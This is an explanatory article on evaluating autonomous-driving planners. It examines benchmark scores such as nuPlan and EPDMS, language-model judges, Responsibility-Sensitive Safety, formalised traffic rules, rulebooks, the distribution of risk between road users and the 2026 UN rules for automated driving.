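*NTR* (2026) also describes the score differently from Waymo, giving the planner the rating of the closest path rather than the best score from any path. If the raters had given 4 points to passing the cyclist at half a metre, a planner that did so would get 4 points at 3 seconds under this version and 10 under Waymo's.

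The minimum score of 4 makes results look better than they are. A planner that turns right when all three rated paths turn left still gets 4 out of 10. Two of the ten best published methods listed in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) average about 7.85, which is less than two thirds of the way from 4 to a perfect 10.

To validate the score, Xu and colleagues improved a planner in three steps, such as giving it more cameras, and its score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. This shows that the score rises with changes that ought to help. A more direct test would compare the scores with people's ratings of the planners' own paths.

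Unlike a planner, the raters could also see what the other road users did next in the recording. A path that was reckless given what the driver could have known may look fine to someone who knows that nothing went wrong.

### Language models as judges

Rating paths by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using vision-language models, which take images and text as input. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave such models two paths for the same scene, the human driver's and one from a fixed collection, and asked which was better. It selected scenes in which EPDMS, a widely used score that combines rules on safety, progress and comfort, was likely to misjudge the human driver.

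EPDMS agreed with the human label in only 41% of the 1,166 test pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 55%. A smaller model that the researchers trained for the task reached 76%. However, the human label favoured the human driver's path in 912 pairs (78%), so always choosing that path would have agreed with the label slightly more often than the trained model did. A tester can do that only with a recording of a human driver in the same situation.

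The trained judge's verdict also changed in 18% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two paths. The lead author labelled the whole test set, so "human judgement" here means one person's judgement. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether other people would agree.

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) used many more labels in *DriveJudge*. They showed people 33,577 two-second clips of human driving, mostly from situations where EPDMS gave the driver a low score, and asked whether the driving was reasonable in context. People judged it reasonable in 85% of the clips. Many of these drivers had a good reason to break a rule, such as crossing into the opposite lane to get around roadworks.

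The researchers then tested several judges on 1,083 clips, of which 76.7% showed reasonable driving. Each judge scored every clip from 0 to 1. The last column shows how often a judge scored a random reasonable clip above a random unreasonable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Correct verdicts with a pass mark of 0.7 | Reasonable clip scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Passing every clip | 76.7% | 50.0% |
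| EPDMS | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 65.7% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 48.6% |
| DriveJudge | 80.9% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.4 could not tell good driving from bad in these clips, as the last column shows. It was right no more often than a judge that passes everything, even though its result in the middle column looks good. General models improve quickly, so newer ones may do better.

In DriveJudge, a language model decides which of seven rules make sense in the scene, and ordinary code measures how well the path follows them. This seems to work better than having the model produce the score. With a smaller model, the same training gave 78.0% in the last column when the model chose rules, and 68.7% when it scored the driving directly. One likely reason is that language models are poor at judging distances in images.

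Raising the pass mark from 0.7 to 0.9 cuts EPDMS's share of correct verdicts from 67% to 44%, because many more reasonable drivers fail. The same change raises DriveJudge's share to 84%.

To train DriveJudge, Sun and colleagues also needed a threshold for each rule. If a clip that people had labelled reasonable scored below the threshold, the rule was treated as not applying to that clip. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that agreed best with the human labels, which was strict for collisions (0.9) and lenient for leaving the drivable area (0.4). It agreed with the labels on 93.8% of clips, but this figure is partly circular because the procedure uses those same labels to decide which rules to ignore, which a tester can't do without already knowing whether the driving was reasonable.

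### Whose judgement counts?

These studies asked different people, who could notice different things. A passenger feels hard braking but may not notice that the car passed half a metre from a cyclist. The cyclist notices the close pass but can't tell how smooth the ride is. An expert with a map and a recording can check the traffic rules but may misjudge how frightening the pass was.

Passengers also differ from each other. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), 43 drivers tried a standard driving function and a version that adapted to them. In their satisfaction ratings, 34 drivers rated the adapted version higher and 6 rated the standard one higher. A single comfort threshold will therefore be wrong for many people.

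People's sense of safety can also differ from their actual safety. Birchler and colleagues found that people rated drives as safer when they could control the car's speed with a keyboard, although they still couldn't steer and some of these drives ended in a crash. Passengers' ratings are good evidence about comfort and trust, but a poor basis for deciding how much room a car should leave a cyclist.

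None of these studies asked people outside the vehicle who were affected by its driving. Some of Birchler and colleagues' participants watched from outside, but they were spectators and not in the car's way. If a passenger rates a close pass 5 and the cyclist being passed rates it 1, the average of 3 describes neither person's experience. A tester setting a threshold for minimum distance therefore needs the cyclist's rating separately.

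## What happens when several metrics are combined into one score?

A tester who has set a threshold for each metric still has a list of results, and one planner rarely beats another on all of them. Benchmarks therefore combine the metrics into one score. The usual formula sets the score to zero for the worst failures and otherwise takes a weighted average of the remaining metrics. This score resembles a planner's cost function and shares its weakness, which is that someone has to choose the weights.

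### The nuPlan score

The nuPlan benchmark uses 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, give each metric a value from 0 to 1 and combine them for each closed-loop scenario:

score = crash × drivable area × direction × minimum progress × (5 × TTC + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

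(The paper leaves out the division by 16, but *Asynchronous Large Language Model Enhanced Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2024) includes it. Without it, a perfect run would score 16.)

The exact limits are in Motional's *nuplan-devkit*, the documentation from the company that built the benchmark. The score is zero if the ego vehicle does any of the following:

- causes a crash with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, or more than one crash with objects such as traffic cones
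- leaves the drivable area by more than 0.3 metres
- travels more than 6 metres against the traffic within one second
- makes less than 20% of the human driver's progress along the route

One at-fault crash with an object halves the score, and so does driving 2 to 6 metres against traffic within one second. A vehicle driving in the oncoming lane at 7 km/h covers less than 2 metres per second, so this rule does not lower its score.

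Among the averaged metrics, time to collision (TTC) counts as 1 if it stays above 0.95 seconds and 0 otherwise. The progress value is the ego vehicle's progress divided by the human driver's, up to a maximum of 1. The speed limit value falls gradually and reaches 0 when the vehicle is on average 8 km/h over the limit. Comfort is 1 only if every measure of acceleration, jerk and turning stays within its limit, which for braking is 4.05 m/s².

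The documentation is inconsistent about driving against the traffic. Its text describes this metric as a multiplier, as the paper does, but its table includes it in the weighted average with a weight of 5. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) includes it in the average, which brings the total weight to 21. A vehicle that drives fast down the wrong side of an empty road scores 0 if the metric is a multiplier, but up to 16/21, or about 0.76, if it is part of the average.

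### The NAVSIM score

In NAVSIM, the planner makes a single plan for the next four seconds of a recorded scene, and a simulator drives it. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) gives the formula for the first version's score, PDMS:

PDMS = crash × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × TTC + 2 × comfort) / 12

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced the present version, NAVSIM v2. It uses EPDMS, the score that *DriveCritic* and *DriveJudge* compared with human judgement. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the official weights, and Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics* lists the multipliers:

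EPDMS = crash × drivable area × direction × traffic lights × (5 × progress + 5 × TTC + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × history comfort + 2 × extended comfort) / 16

*ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) explains that history comfort takes into account the vehicle's motion just before the plan, while extended comfort compares successive plans. The extra terms reduce the penalty for a near miss. A path that fails only on TTC loses 42% of its score under PDMS but 31% under EPDMS.

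EPDMS also has a filter that gives the planner full marks on any rule the human driver broke in the same scene. For example, if the human driver crossed into the opposite lane to get around a parked van, the planner gets full marks for direction. This prevents some false rejections, but the filter doesn't compare how badly the planner and the human broke the rule, so a planner that stays in the opposite lane for the whole four seconds also gets full marks.

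An early version of the official code applied this filter incorrectly. *DriveFuture* (2026) therefore reports two scores, EPDMS and EPDMS\*, and uses the second only to compare with older results.

NAVSIM v2 has an ordinary test set, navtest, and a harder one, navhard, which adds a second stage. After scoring the planner's first plan, navhard tests the planner from several simulated situations near where that plan ends. It then multiplies the first-stage score by a weighted average of the second-stage scores, giving more weight to situations closer to the end of the plan. A planner that scores 0.9 in the first stage and has a weighted average of 0.7 in the second gets 0.63.

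Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, built a planner that scored 90.2 out of 100 on navtest and 51.8 on navhard. Multiplying the scores from navhard's two stages explains only a small part of this drop, because a planner that scored 90 in both stages would still get 81.

### A ranking that depends on one weight

An invented example shows how much the nuPlan weights matter. The ego vehicle comes up behind a slow cyclist. On the first path, it brakes at 5 m/s² and then follows the cyclist, making half the human driver's progress. On the second, it swerves around the cyclist when the TTC is down to 0.9 seconds.

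| | Brake and follow | Swerve late |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 1 | 0 |
| Progress | 0.5 | 1 |
| Speed limit | 1 | 1 |
| Comfort | 0 | 1 |
| Score with a TTC weight of 5 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Score with a TTC weight of 4 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

With the official TTC weight of 5, braking scores slightly higher than the late swerve. The two score the same at a weight of 4.5, and the swerve scores higher at 4. Even with the official weights, the swerve would score higher if the braking vehicle made less than 40% of the human driver's progress.

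The weights set how much each metric counts relative to the others. A TTC of 0.9 seconds lowers the weighted average as much as losing all progress, and a single hard stop lowers it as much as losing 40% of progress. But TTC is scored pass/fail, so 0.1 seconds lowers the average no more than 0.9 seconds, and 1.0 second doesn't lower it at all. Progress is also subject to the 20% minimum. If the human driver passed the cyclist and the planner waits until its progress falls to 15%, it scores 0, while the late swerve still gets 0.69.

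Karnchanachari and colleagues describe their formula as an initial proposal that they tuned by hand. They also warn that their metrics reward conservative driving, since a planner that stays on the road and doesn't crash may outscore one that drives more like a person. The example shows that, depending on the scenario, the formula can also give the riskier path a higher score.

A crash multiplies a scenario's score by zero, but the final score is an average over all scenarios. A planner that crashes in 5 of 100 scenarios and scores 0.95 in the others averages 0.90, so it ranks above a planner that never crashes and scores 0.88 every time.

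Leaving a metric out of the formula has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. The nuPlan score has no term for red lights, and EPDMS has none for speeding. Neither includes minimum distance. If the ego vehicle passes 10 centimetres from a cyclist while both travel straight ahead, their predicted outlines never touch, so the vehicle still gets full marks for TTC in nuPlan.

### Distance from a human driver's path

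Before combined scores became common, researchers mostly judged a planned path by its average distance from the path a human driver took. This distance is easy to compute and needs no weights, but a path that leads to a crash can score better than a safe one.

Suppose a box one metre wide lies in the middle of a wide one-way street. The ego vehicle is 1.8 metres wide and approaches at 10 m/s. In the recording, a human driver passes the box on the left, with the car's centre 2 metres from the centre of the box, which leaves a gap of 0.6 metres. The table gives the distance between the human driver's position and three planned paths.

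| Planned path | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | After 4 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight into the box | 1 m | 2 m | 2 m | 1 m | 1.5 m |
| Around it on the right, with the same gap | 2 m | 4 m | 4 m | 2 m | 3.0 m |
| Brake gently and stop 5 m before it | 1.6 m | 5.4 m | 11.4 m | 20.0 m | 9.6 m |

The only path that hits the box has the best average. Stopping has the worst because the human driver keeps moving away.

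Collecting more recordings doesn't necessarily help. If half of all drivers pass the box on each side, a path through its middle is always 2 metres from the human driver at that point, for a mean squared distance of 4 m². A path on either side matches half the drivers exactly but is 4 metres from the others, for a mean squared distance of 8 m². A planner trained to minimize squared distance would learn to hit the box.

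nuPlan's separate open-loop score uses limits instead of the raw distance, but it has much the same problem. It tolerates an average distance of up to 8 metres, so driving into the box and passing on the right would both get full marks. Stopping would count as a miss, because the path is more than 6 metres from the human driver's within three seconds.

Studies up to 2024 showed that this problem also affects real planners. Karnchanachari and colleagues compared UrbanDriver, a neural network trained to imitate human drivers, with a simple planner that follows the lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. UrbanDriver scored 0.90 in the open-loop test and the simple planner scored 0.30. In closed-loop tests with recorded traffic, the simple planner scored higher, at 0.73 to UrbanDriver's 0.68.

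OpenDriveLab (2025), which runs the NAVSIM challenge, presents NAVSIM's simulation-based scores as a response to this mismatch and ranks entries by EPDMS. Under NAVSIM, the path that hits the box would fail, and paths that pass it on either side could score highly. NAVSIM is still not a full closed-loop test, because the planner cannot revise its plan during the four seconds. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) classes NAVSIM's scores as open-loop metrics.

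*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* and *ActWorld-JEPA*, both from November 2026, still report distance from the human path alongside NAVSIM scores. Cho and colleagues report it with separate rates for crashes and for leaving the road, and those rates would at least reveal that the planner drove into the box.

### Low crash rates from hard braking

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 researchers and practitioners for *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*. One practitioner wrote that "a good metric does not equal a good driving performance" and gave the example of a system that has a low collision rate because it often brakes hard, which may cause rear-end crashes or annoy passengers. This is an illustration, not a measurement, but the nuPlan formula shows how it could happen.

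A planner that brakes too hard in every scenario loses all its comfort points, which are 2 of 16, but still scores 0.875 if it does everything else well. nuPlan also doesn't compute TTC for vehicles behind the ego vehicle, or count a collision as the ego vehicle's fault if one of them runs into it. The score therefore hardly reflects the danger that hard braking poses to people in the vehicles behind.

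### Planners built to maximize the score

Developers can also design a planner around the score. This is easy with NAVSIM because its score, PDMS, is adapted from the function that a rule-based planner, PDM, uses to choose its path, as *DriveFuture* explains. A planner that chose its path with the same function would do well on the benchmark whether or not the weights reflect good driving.

Some developers train for the score directly. *CaRL* (2025) describes a planner that learns by trial and error in simulation. For a second version, the researchers changed the reward to match nuPlan's weights and doubled the training to a billion samples, with the stated aim of maximizing the nuPlan score.

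Some planners run the benchmark's checks while driving. Jain and colleagues removed a step from a published planner, Drive-JEPA, because that step ran NAVSIM's comfort check on the plans during the test. This isn't necessarily cheating, since a real car could run such a check too. But a planner that has already applied the test's comfort rule will pass it, so passing is weak evidence that passengers would be comfortable.

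A planner's good score may also depend on familiar surroundings. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested planners developed on nuPlan in 1,182 new scenarios from four German cities and San Francisco. The scores of planners that imitate human drivers fell by up to 76%, even though the researchers had relaxed several limits. For example, a vehicle could leave the drivable area by 3 metres instead of 0.3.

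CaRL was trained on a reward similar to the score, but it was not especially fragile. It coped better with the new cities than the imitating planners did, and it lost at most 8% of its score when the researchers added random errors to the steering and acceleration.

### High scores without a reaction to hazards

The clearest evidence that a high score can mislead comes from *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026), which tested six end-to-end models built on large language or video models. It inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into thousands of real driving scenes. It placed each object where the ego vehicle would arrive 0.5 to 2 seconds later if it drove as the human driver had.

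For each scene, the researchers took the plan a model made with the object visible and the plan it made without the object, and judged both as if the object were there. A plan was safe if it caused no at-fault crash and, where map data allowed the check, stayed on the drivable area. The difference between the two shares of safe plans measures how much the model's reaction to the object helped.

Seeing the pedestrian hardly helped the four models trained on NAVSIM. With a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, it raised their share of safe plans by 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points. When these models hit something, they had slowed by less than 2 km/h on average. Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained mainly on other data, had the best result for a standing pedestrian. Its share of safe plans rose by 35.7 points, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe.

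The researchers also compared versions of two models from successive stages of training. In the last stage, the models learned by trial and error with PDMS as the reward. The table covers objects two seconds ahead and speeds below 20 km/h. The last three columns give the percentage-point gain in safe plans.

| Model and training stage | PDMS | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
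|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, first stage | 84.1 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| ReCogDrive, after imitating drivers | 86.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| ReCogDrive, after training on PDMS | 90.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM, after imitating drivers | 90.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| SimWAM, after training on PDMS | 91.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 4.1 |

At every stage, the score rose and the reactions became weaker. The reactions weakened most when ReCogDrive learned to imitate drivers, before it was trained on PDMS, and the part of the model that produces the path changed at the same time. These results therefore don't prove that training on PDMS causes the weaker reactions.

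The choice of scenes is the more likely cause. Emergencies are rare in the NAVSIM data, so learning to brake for them barely raises a model's score, however the metrics are weighted.

Unrealistic pictures probably don't explain the models' failure, since an ordinary object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images. The test is open-loop, though, so a model gets no credit if it starts braking a few plans later.

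The researchers then used edited scenes to train an earlier version of ReCogDrive to brake. The first row of the next table covers all the inserted objects and distances, and the other rows give results on NAVSIM's ordinary test set.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in safe plans when the object is visible | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
| No at-fault crash | 98.1 | 98.7 |
| Drivable area | 94.4 | 94.5 |
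| TTC | 94.2 | 94.9 |
| Progress | 80.6 | 79.3 |
| Comfort | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| PDMS | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The model that brakes for pedestrians has the lower PDMS because it makes slightly less progress on ordinary drives. Nearly every plan in the table gets full marks for comfort, so its sixth of the weight in the average doesn't help distinguish these two versions.

### One number or several

A single score is still useful. A competition with dozens of entries needs a way to rank them, and a planner that learns by trial and error needs one number to maximize. An engineer who tests a new version of the planner every night can set an alarm for a drop in the score and check individual metrics only when it goes off. For all three purposes, a formula that everyone can inspect is better than an unstated preference.

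As a regression test, however, the score can miss both good and bad changes. An engineer who saw only that PDMS fell from 86.2 to 86.0 would probably ignore or reject the change. The separate metrics would show fewer crashes and less progress, so the engineer could ask whether the exchange was worthwhile. The hazard test, which isn't part of the score, would answer that question.

Some benchmarks now publish more than one number. *nuPlan-R* (2025) reports the nuPlan score along with a success rate, which is the share of scenarios with a score above zero, and an all-core pass rate, which is the share in which every core metric is above 0.5. In the earlier example, the planner that crashes in 5 of 100 scenarios has the higher average score, but its success rate would be 95%, compared with 100% for the other planner.

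*Driving on Registers* (2026) notes that any average lets a planner make up for less comfort with more progress. Another option is to rank the rules by priority instead of weighting them.

When metrics are reported separately, a developer can choose a planner without weighting them if it is at least as good as the others on every metric. Otherwise, someone still has to judge which differences matter, and a developer with ten metrics can easily emphasize the three that improved.

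As a compromise, *nuReasoning* (2026) reports results under five sets of weights, including one that puts half the weight on progress and one that puts half on comfort. Readers can then see whether one planner comes first under all five or whether the winner depends on the weights, as it did for the late swerve around the cyclist.

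## Why is there no general definition of a valid path?

A combined score can rank two planners, but it doesn't define which paths are valid. Researchers have tried to write such a definition as a formula for blame, as traffic rules in formal logic, and as a ranking of rules by priority. Each attempt works for part of driving and depends on numbers or priorities that somebody has to choose.

### Blame as a formula

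Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Xiao and colleagues used for one of their reference drivers, comes from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published it in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Its best-known rule sets the distance a car must keep from the one ahead:

safe distance = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

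Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst case for both cars. The car in front brakes as hard as it can, at rate B. The car behind accelerates at rate a during its response time of ρ seconds, then brakes at only b. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and a is 2 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 seconds, b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance is

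10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

The next table starts with these values and then changes one of them at a time.

| Response time | Braking of the car behind | Braking of the car in front | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 1.0 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |

An ego vehicle following at 30 metres breaks the rule in the first two rows and obeys it in the last two. The 2022 standard IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions that such a safety model has to make, but leaves the values to its users.

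Under RSS, once the distance falls below the safe value, the driver behind has the response time to react and must then brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again. That driver is to blame for a resulting crash only if they fail to do this. RSS has similar rules for sideways distance, so a car that swerves in just ahead of the ego vehicle is to blame if they collide. Other rules cover right of way and places where a driver can't see far. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove mathematically that no two cars collide if everyone responds as required and nobody exceeds the assumed limits, a guarantee that no driving metric offers.

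The drawback is that RSS rejects some driving that most people would accept. Planner A in the earlier comparison started to brake 56 metres behind a slower car, at a gentle 1 m/s². With the values in the first row, the safe distance at that moment is 59.1 metres, so planner A was already too close and should have braked at 4 m/s² or more. If b is 5 m/s² instead, the safe distance is 48.1 metres, so the way planner A began is acceptable. Planner A still fails later because it ends up only 6 metres behind the other car, which seems a fair verdict.

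RSS also accepts driving that nobody wants, because its formula only defines who is to blame for a crash. A vehicle that never leaves its parking space keeps every safe distance, and so does one that repeatedly brakes and accelerates along an empty road.

### Traffic rules as logic

Traffic law covers much more of driving than following distance, and a computer can check a law once somebody has translated it into formal logic. Signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, suits this purpose because its statements are about quantities that change over time. "Always keep more than 2 metres away" becomes

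always (distance > 2)

A run either satisfies this or doesn't. Later researchers added a robustness value, which measures by how much. For "always", it is the margin at the worst moment:

robustness = the smallest value of (distance − 2) during the run = minimum distance − 2

A run with a minimum distance of 3.1 metres has a robustness of +1.1, and a run with 1.4 metres has −0.6. Robustness is positive when the run obeys the rule and negative when it breaks it. For this rule, the logic only adds a threshold to minimum distance. It also has the same weakness, since a harmless stop 1.5 metres behind a car at a red light scores −0.5.

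Logic is useful when a rule has conditions or an order of events. A tester can apply the rule only when the ego vehicle is moving faster than 10 km/h, so that stopping at the red light doesn't violate it. But a car that passes a row of parked cars at 20 km/h, one metre away from them, would still violate the rule, so the tester needs another condition and probably another threshold.

Robustness also gets harder to interpret when a formula contains several rules. The robustness of two rules joined by "and" is the smaller of their margins, even if one is in metres and the other in metres per second. Suppose a run clears the distance rule by 0.5 metres and stays 0.3 m/s under the speed limit. Its robustness is 0.3, set by the speed rule. If the tester measures speed in km/h, the speed margin becomes 1.1 and the robustness becomes 0.5, set by the distance rule. A tester can divide each margin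 by a typical value first, but choosing those values is much like choosing the weights in a combined score.

Formal traffic law is still a good way to find faults. *LawBreaker* (2022), by Yang Sun, Christopher Poskitt and colleagues, translates Chinese traffic law into a language based on this logic and searches for scenarios in which Apollo breaks the law. The tool found 14 kinds of violation, and 173 of its test cases caused accidents.

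### What happens to "without good reason"

Laws are written for people, who can fill in what the text leaves open. German traffic law has many passages that leave details open, and anyone turning them into formulas has to specify those details.

| Rule in German law | What a formula needs |
|---|---|
| Leave sufficient room when passing a cyclist | A distance |
| Don't brake sharply without a compelling reason if somebody is behind | A braking limit and a list of compelling reasons |
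| Don't drive so slowly, without good reason, that you hold up traffic | A speed and a list of good reasons |

Lawmakers solved the first problem in 2020 by defining sufficient room for a car passing a cyclist as at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere. A similar definition is unlikely for the other two, because nobody can list every good reason to brake or drive slowly.

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated motorway rules into temporal logic, using both legal texts and court decisions, and checked the driving of more than 2,500 recorded vehicles against them. Their rule against needless braking is based on how hard a vehicle brakes and whether the vehicle ahead explains it. This is sensible for a motorway, but a planner that brakes for a deer, or for a mattress that has fallen off a lorry, has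 a compelling reason that involves no vehicle ahead.

The phrase "when safe" is a bigger problem. If a driver may change lanes only when it is safe, the formula needs a definition of safe, which is what the tester was looking for to begin with. The tester can use the RSS distance, along with its assumptions about response time and braking. The check is then exact and repeatable, but people still have to judge whether the formula means the same as the law, which is why *AutoMT* used experts to compare its relations with the traffic rules.

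### When every path breaks a rule

Suppose a broken-down van blocks the ego vehicle's lane, next to a solid centre line. The ego vehicle can cross the line or wait behind the van, perhaps for an hour, and hold up everyone behind it. If a valid path must obey every rule, there is no valid path past the van, although most drivers would check for oncoming traffic and go round.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi et al., 2019) deals with such conflicts by ranking the rules, a method developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, and each rule has a measure of how badly a path breaks it. Some pairs of rules can be left unranked.

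Path X is at least as good as path Y if, for every rule that X breaks more badly than Y does, there is a higher-priority rule that X breaks less badly than Y does. In the next example, the van's driver is standing in the road beside it. Avoiding a collision has the highest priority and avoiding delay the lowest. Leaving the driver at least 1 metre of room and staying behind the solid line rank between these, and neither has priority over the other. None of the three paths causes a collision.

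| Path | Short of 1 m from the van's driver | Over the solid line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 0.5 m | 0.6 m | 0 s |
| Pass wide | 0 m | 1.1 m | 0 s |
| Wait for a tow truck | 0 m | 0 m | 3,600 s |

The first two paths are incomparable. Passing close is worse for the van's driver but complies better with the solid-line rule, and no higher rule decides between them. In Barr and colleagues' terms, this is an oracle that sometimes returns no verdict. That may reflect the conflict more accurately than a weighted score, which always produces a winner, but the planner still has to act.

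Waiting ranks above the other two paths because it breaks only the lowest-priority rule. The rulebook's designers would hardly want this result. They could rank delay above the solid line, which would make passing wide the best path. But even a tiny difference on a higher rule outweighs any difference on a lower one, so the planner would also cross a solid line to save half a second behind a slow tractor. To prevent that, the designers could count only delays of more than 30 seconds, but then they would again have to choose a threshold.

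Priorities have advantages over weights. No amount of comfort or progress can make up for a collision, and a reader can see which rule takes precedence without arithmetic. A company can also start with an incomplete order and add rankings later, for example to suit the law of another country. But a rulebook only compares paths, so it can show that passing wide is better than passing close, but not that passing wide is good enough to meet a test's standard.

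### The path alone is not enough

A general definition is hard to write mainly because the same path can be valid on one day and not on another. The existence of many acceptable paths is a smaller problem, because a definition could describe a whole set of them, as RSS does.

A vehicle travelling along a street at 43 km/h (12 m/s) needs 15 metres to stop if it responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². If it can see the whole pavement and the pavement is empty, this is ordinary driving. But if a child could step out from a gap behind a parked van 7 metres ahead, the vehicle would have to slow to 26 km/h to be able to stop within that distance.

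The recorded path is the same in both cases, and so is every metric computed from it if no child appears. A tester therefore has to know what the ego vehicle could see, which the positions of other road users don't show. The tester also has to decide which hidden dangers a driver should allow for. Few people slow to 26 km/h for every parked van, though many would slow down outside a school. A planner that slowed that much for every van would hold up traffic on a street full of them.

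Whether a path is valid also depends on what other people know. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) simulated a planner that estimates how well other drivers can predict its movements. In one merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap between two cars when it assumed that their drivers could predict it well, but slowed down and merged behind them when it assumed that they couldn't. The road, the cars and their speeds were the same in both cases. Both choices seem reasonable, but a tester with only the recorded positions could not tell which one was right for the situation.

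### Whose risk counts?

Even with complete knowledge, people could disagree about the right path because the path divides risk between them. Suppose the ego vehicle is already alongside a cyclist when a lorry comes round the bend. The invented figures below give the number of serious injuries per million such encounters.

| Position | Passengers | Cyclist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 8 | 9 |
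| In the middle | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Close to the lorry | 5 | 3 | 8 |

A planner that protects its passengers steers towards the cyclist, one that protects the cyclist steers towards the lorry, and one that minimises the total stays in the middle. Better sensors or more accurate predictions would improve the figures in the table, but they wouldn't determine which column to use.

Tolksdorf and colleagues compared these three policies in simulation. They define risk as the expected severity of a collision, so it depends on how likely a collision is and how bad it would be. An egoistic planner counts only the risk to the ego vehicle, an altruistic planner counts only the risk to others, and a collective planner uses the average of the two. All three also try to follow their route at the intended speed. They ran 683 scenarios at T-junctions, merges and a highway. Each scenario was run once with the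 egoistic planner and three times with each of the others, to vary how predictable the ego vehicle was.

The collective planner's own risk was 7.5% to 8.7% higher than the egoistic planner's, while the risk to each of the other road users was 8.4% to 22.3% lower. These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be subtracted from each other, but total risk was also the same or lower with the collective planner. The altruistic planner did worst overall because its own risk was high and other road users weren't consistently much safer than with the collective planner.

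In one example, where the ego vehicle had to turn left at a T-junction, the egoistic planner turned before another car arrived, while the collective and altruistic planners stopped and let the car pass. Yet across the T-junction scenarios, the average distance to the closest object was 4.1 metres for the egoistic planner, 4.1 to 4.2 metres for the collective one and only 3.6 to 4.0 metres for the altruistic one. A tester who looked only at this distance would see almost no difference between the egoistic and collective planners, and might mistake the altruistic planner for the most egoistic.

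The results depend on some large assumptions. The other vehicles did not react to the ego vehicle, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about it. The study's measure of risk to others also rises when the ego vehicle is hard to predict, so it includes some surprise as well as physical danger. The reductions are in calculated risk, and injuries may not fall to the same degree.

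Taking the average of the two risks is a value choice too. One could argue that the cyclist's risk should count for more, because the passengers chose to ride in the vehicle and the cyclist didn't. An earlier planner that Tolksdorf and colleagues discuss was meant to distribute risk fairly by following four ethical principles, but critics objected that the principles directly conflict in some scenarios.

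### A careful driver, in law

Lawmakers have adopted a general standard because they can't wait for philosophers to agree. In June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and that its manufacturer must show it poses no unreasonable risk. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules cover systems that let the driver look away from the road in at least some situations, and all higher levels of automation.

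The forum produced two texts with different legal effects. One is a global technical regulation, GTR No. 26. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries that signed the underlying agreement are expected to begin the process of adopting the GTR into national law, but can decide that they cannot. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries where an authority approves vehicles before they go on sale. It can't take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the new rules to enter into force within about a month. The United Nations (2026) formally notified countries of the regulation on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

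Neither the standard nor the detailed requirements contain a formula for good driving. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January draft, quotes requirements that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the system should try to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. The draft set no quantitative performance requirements, so it left open when a system has caused a collision and when a collision is unavoidable. Blame rules and reference drivers are meant to answer those questions.

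The manufacturer submits a safety case in place of fixed tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Authorities can examine the argument, inspect the company's processes and ask for more tests. This is a reasonable way to regulate something that nobody can define, but it fits badly with American law. Sidley points out that US vehicle safety standards have to be specific and objective, and thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations.

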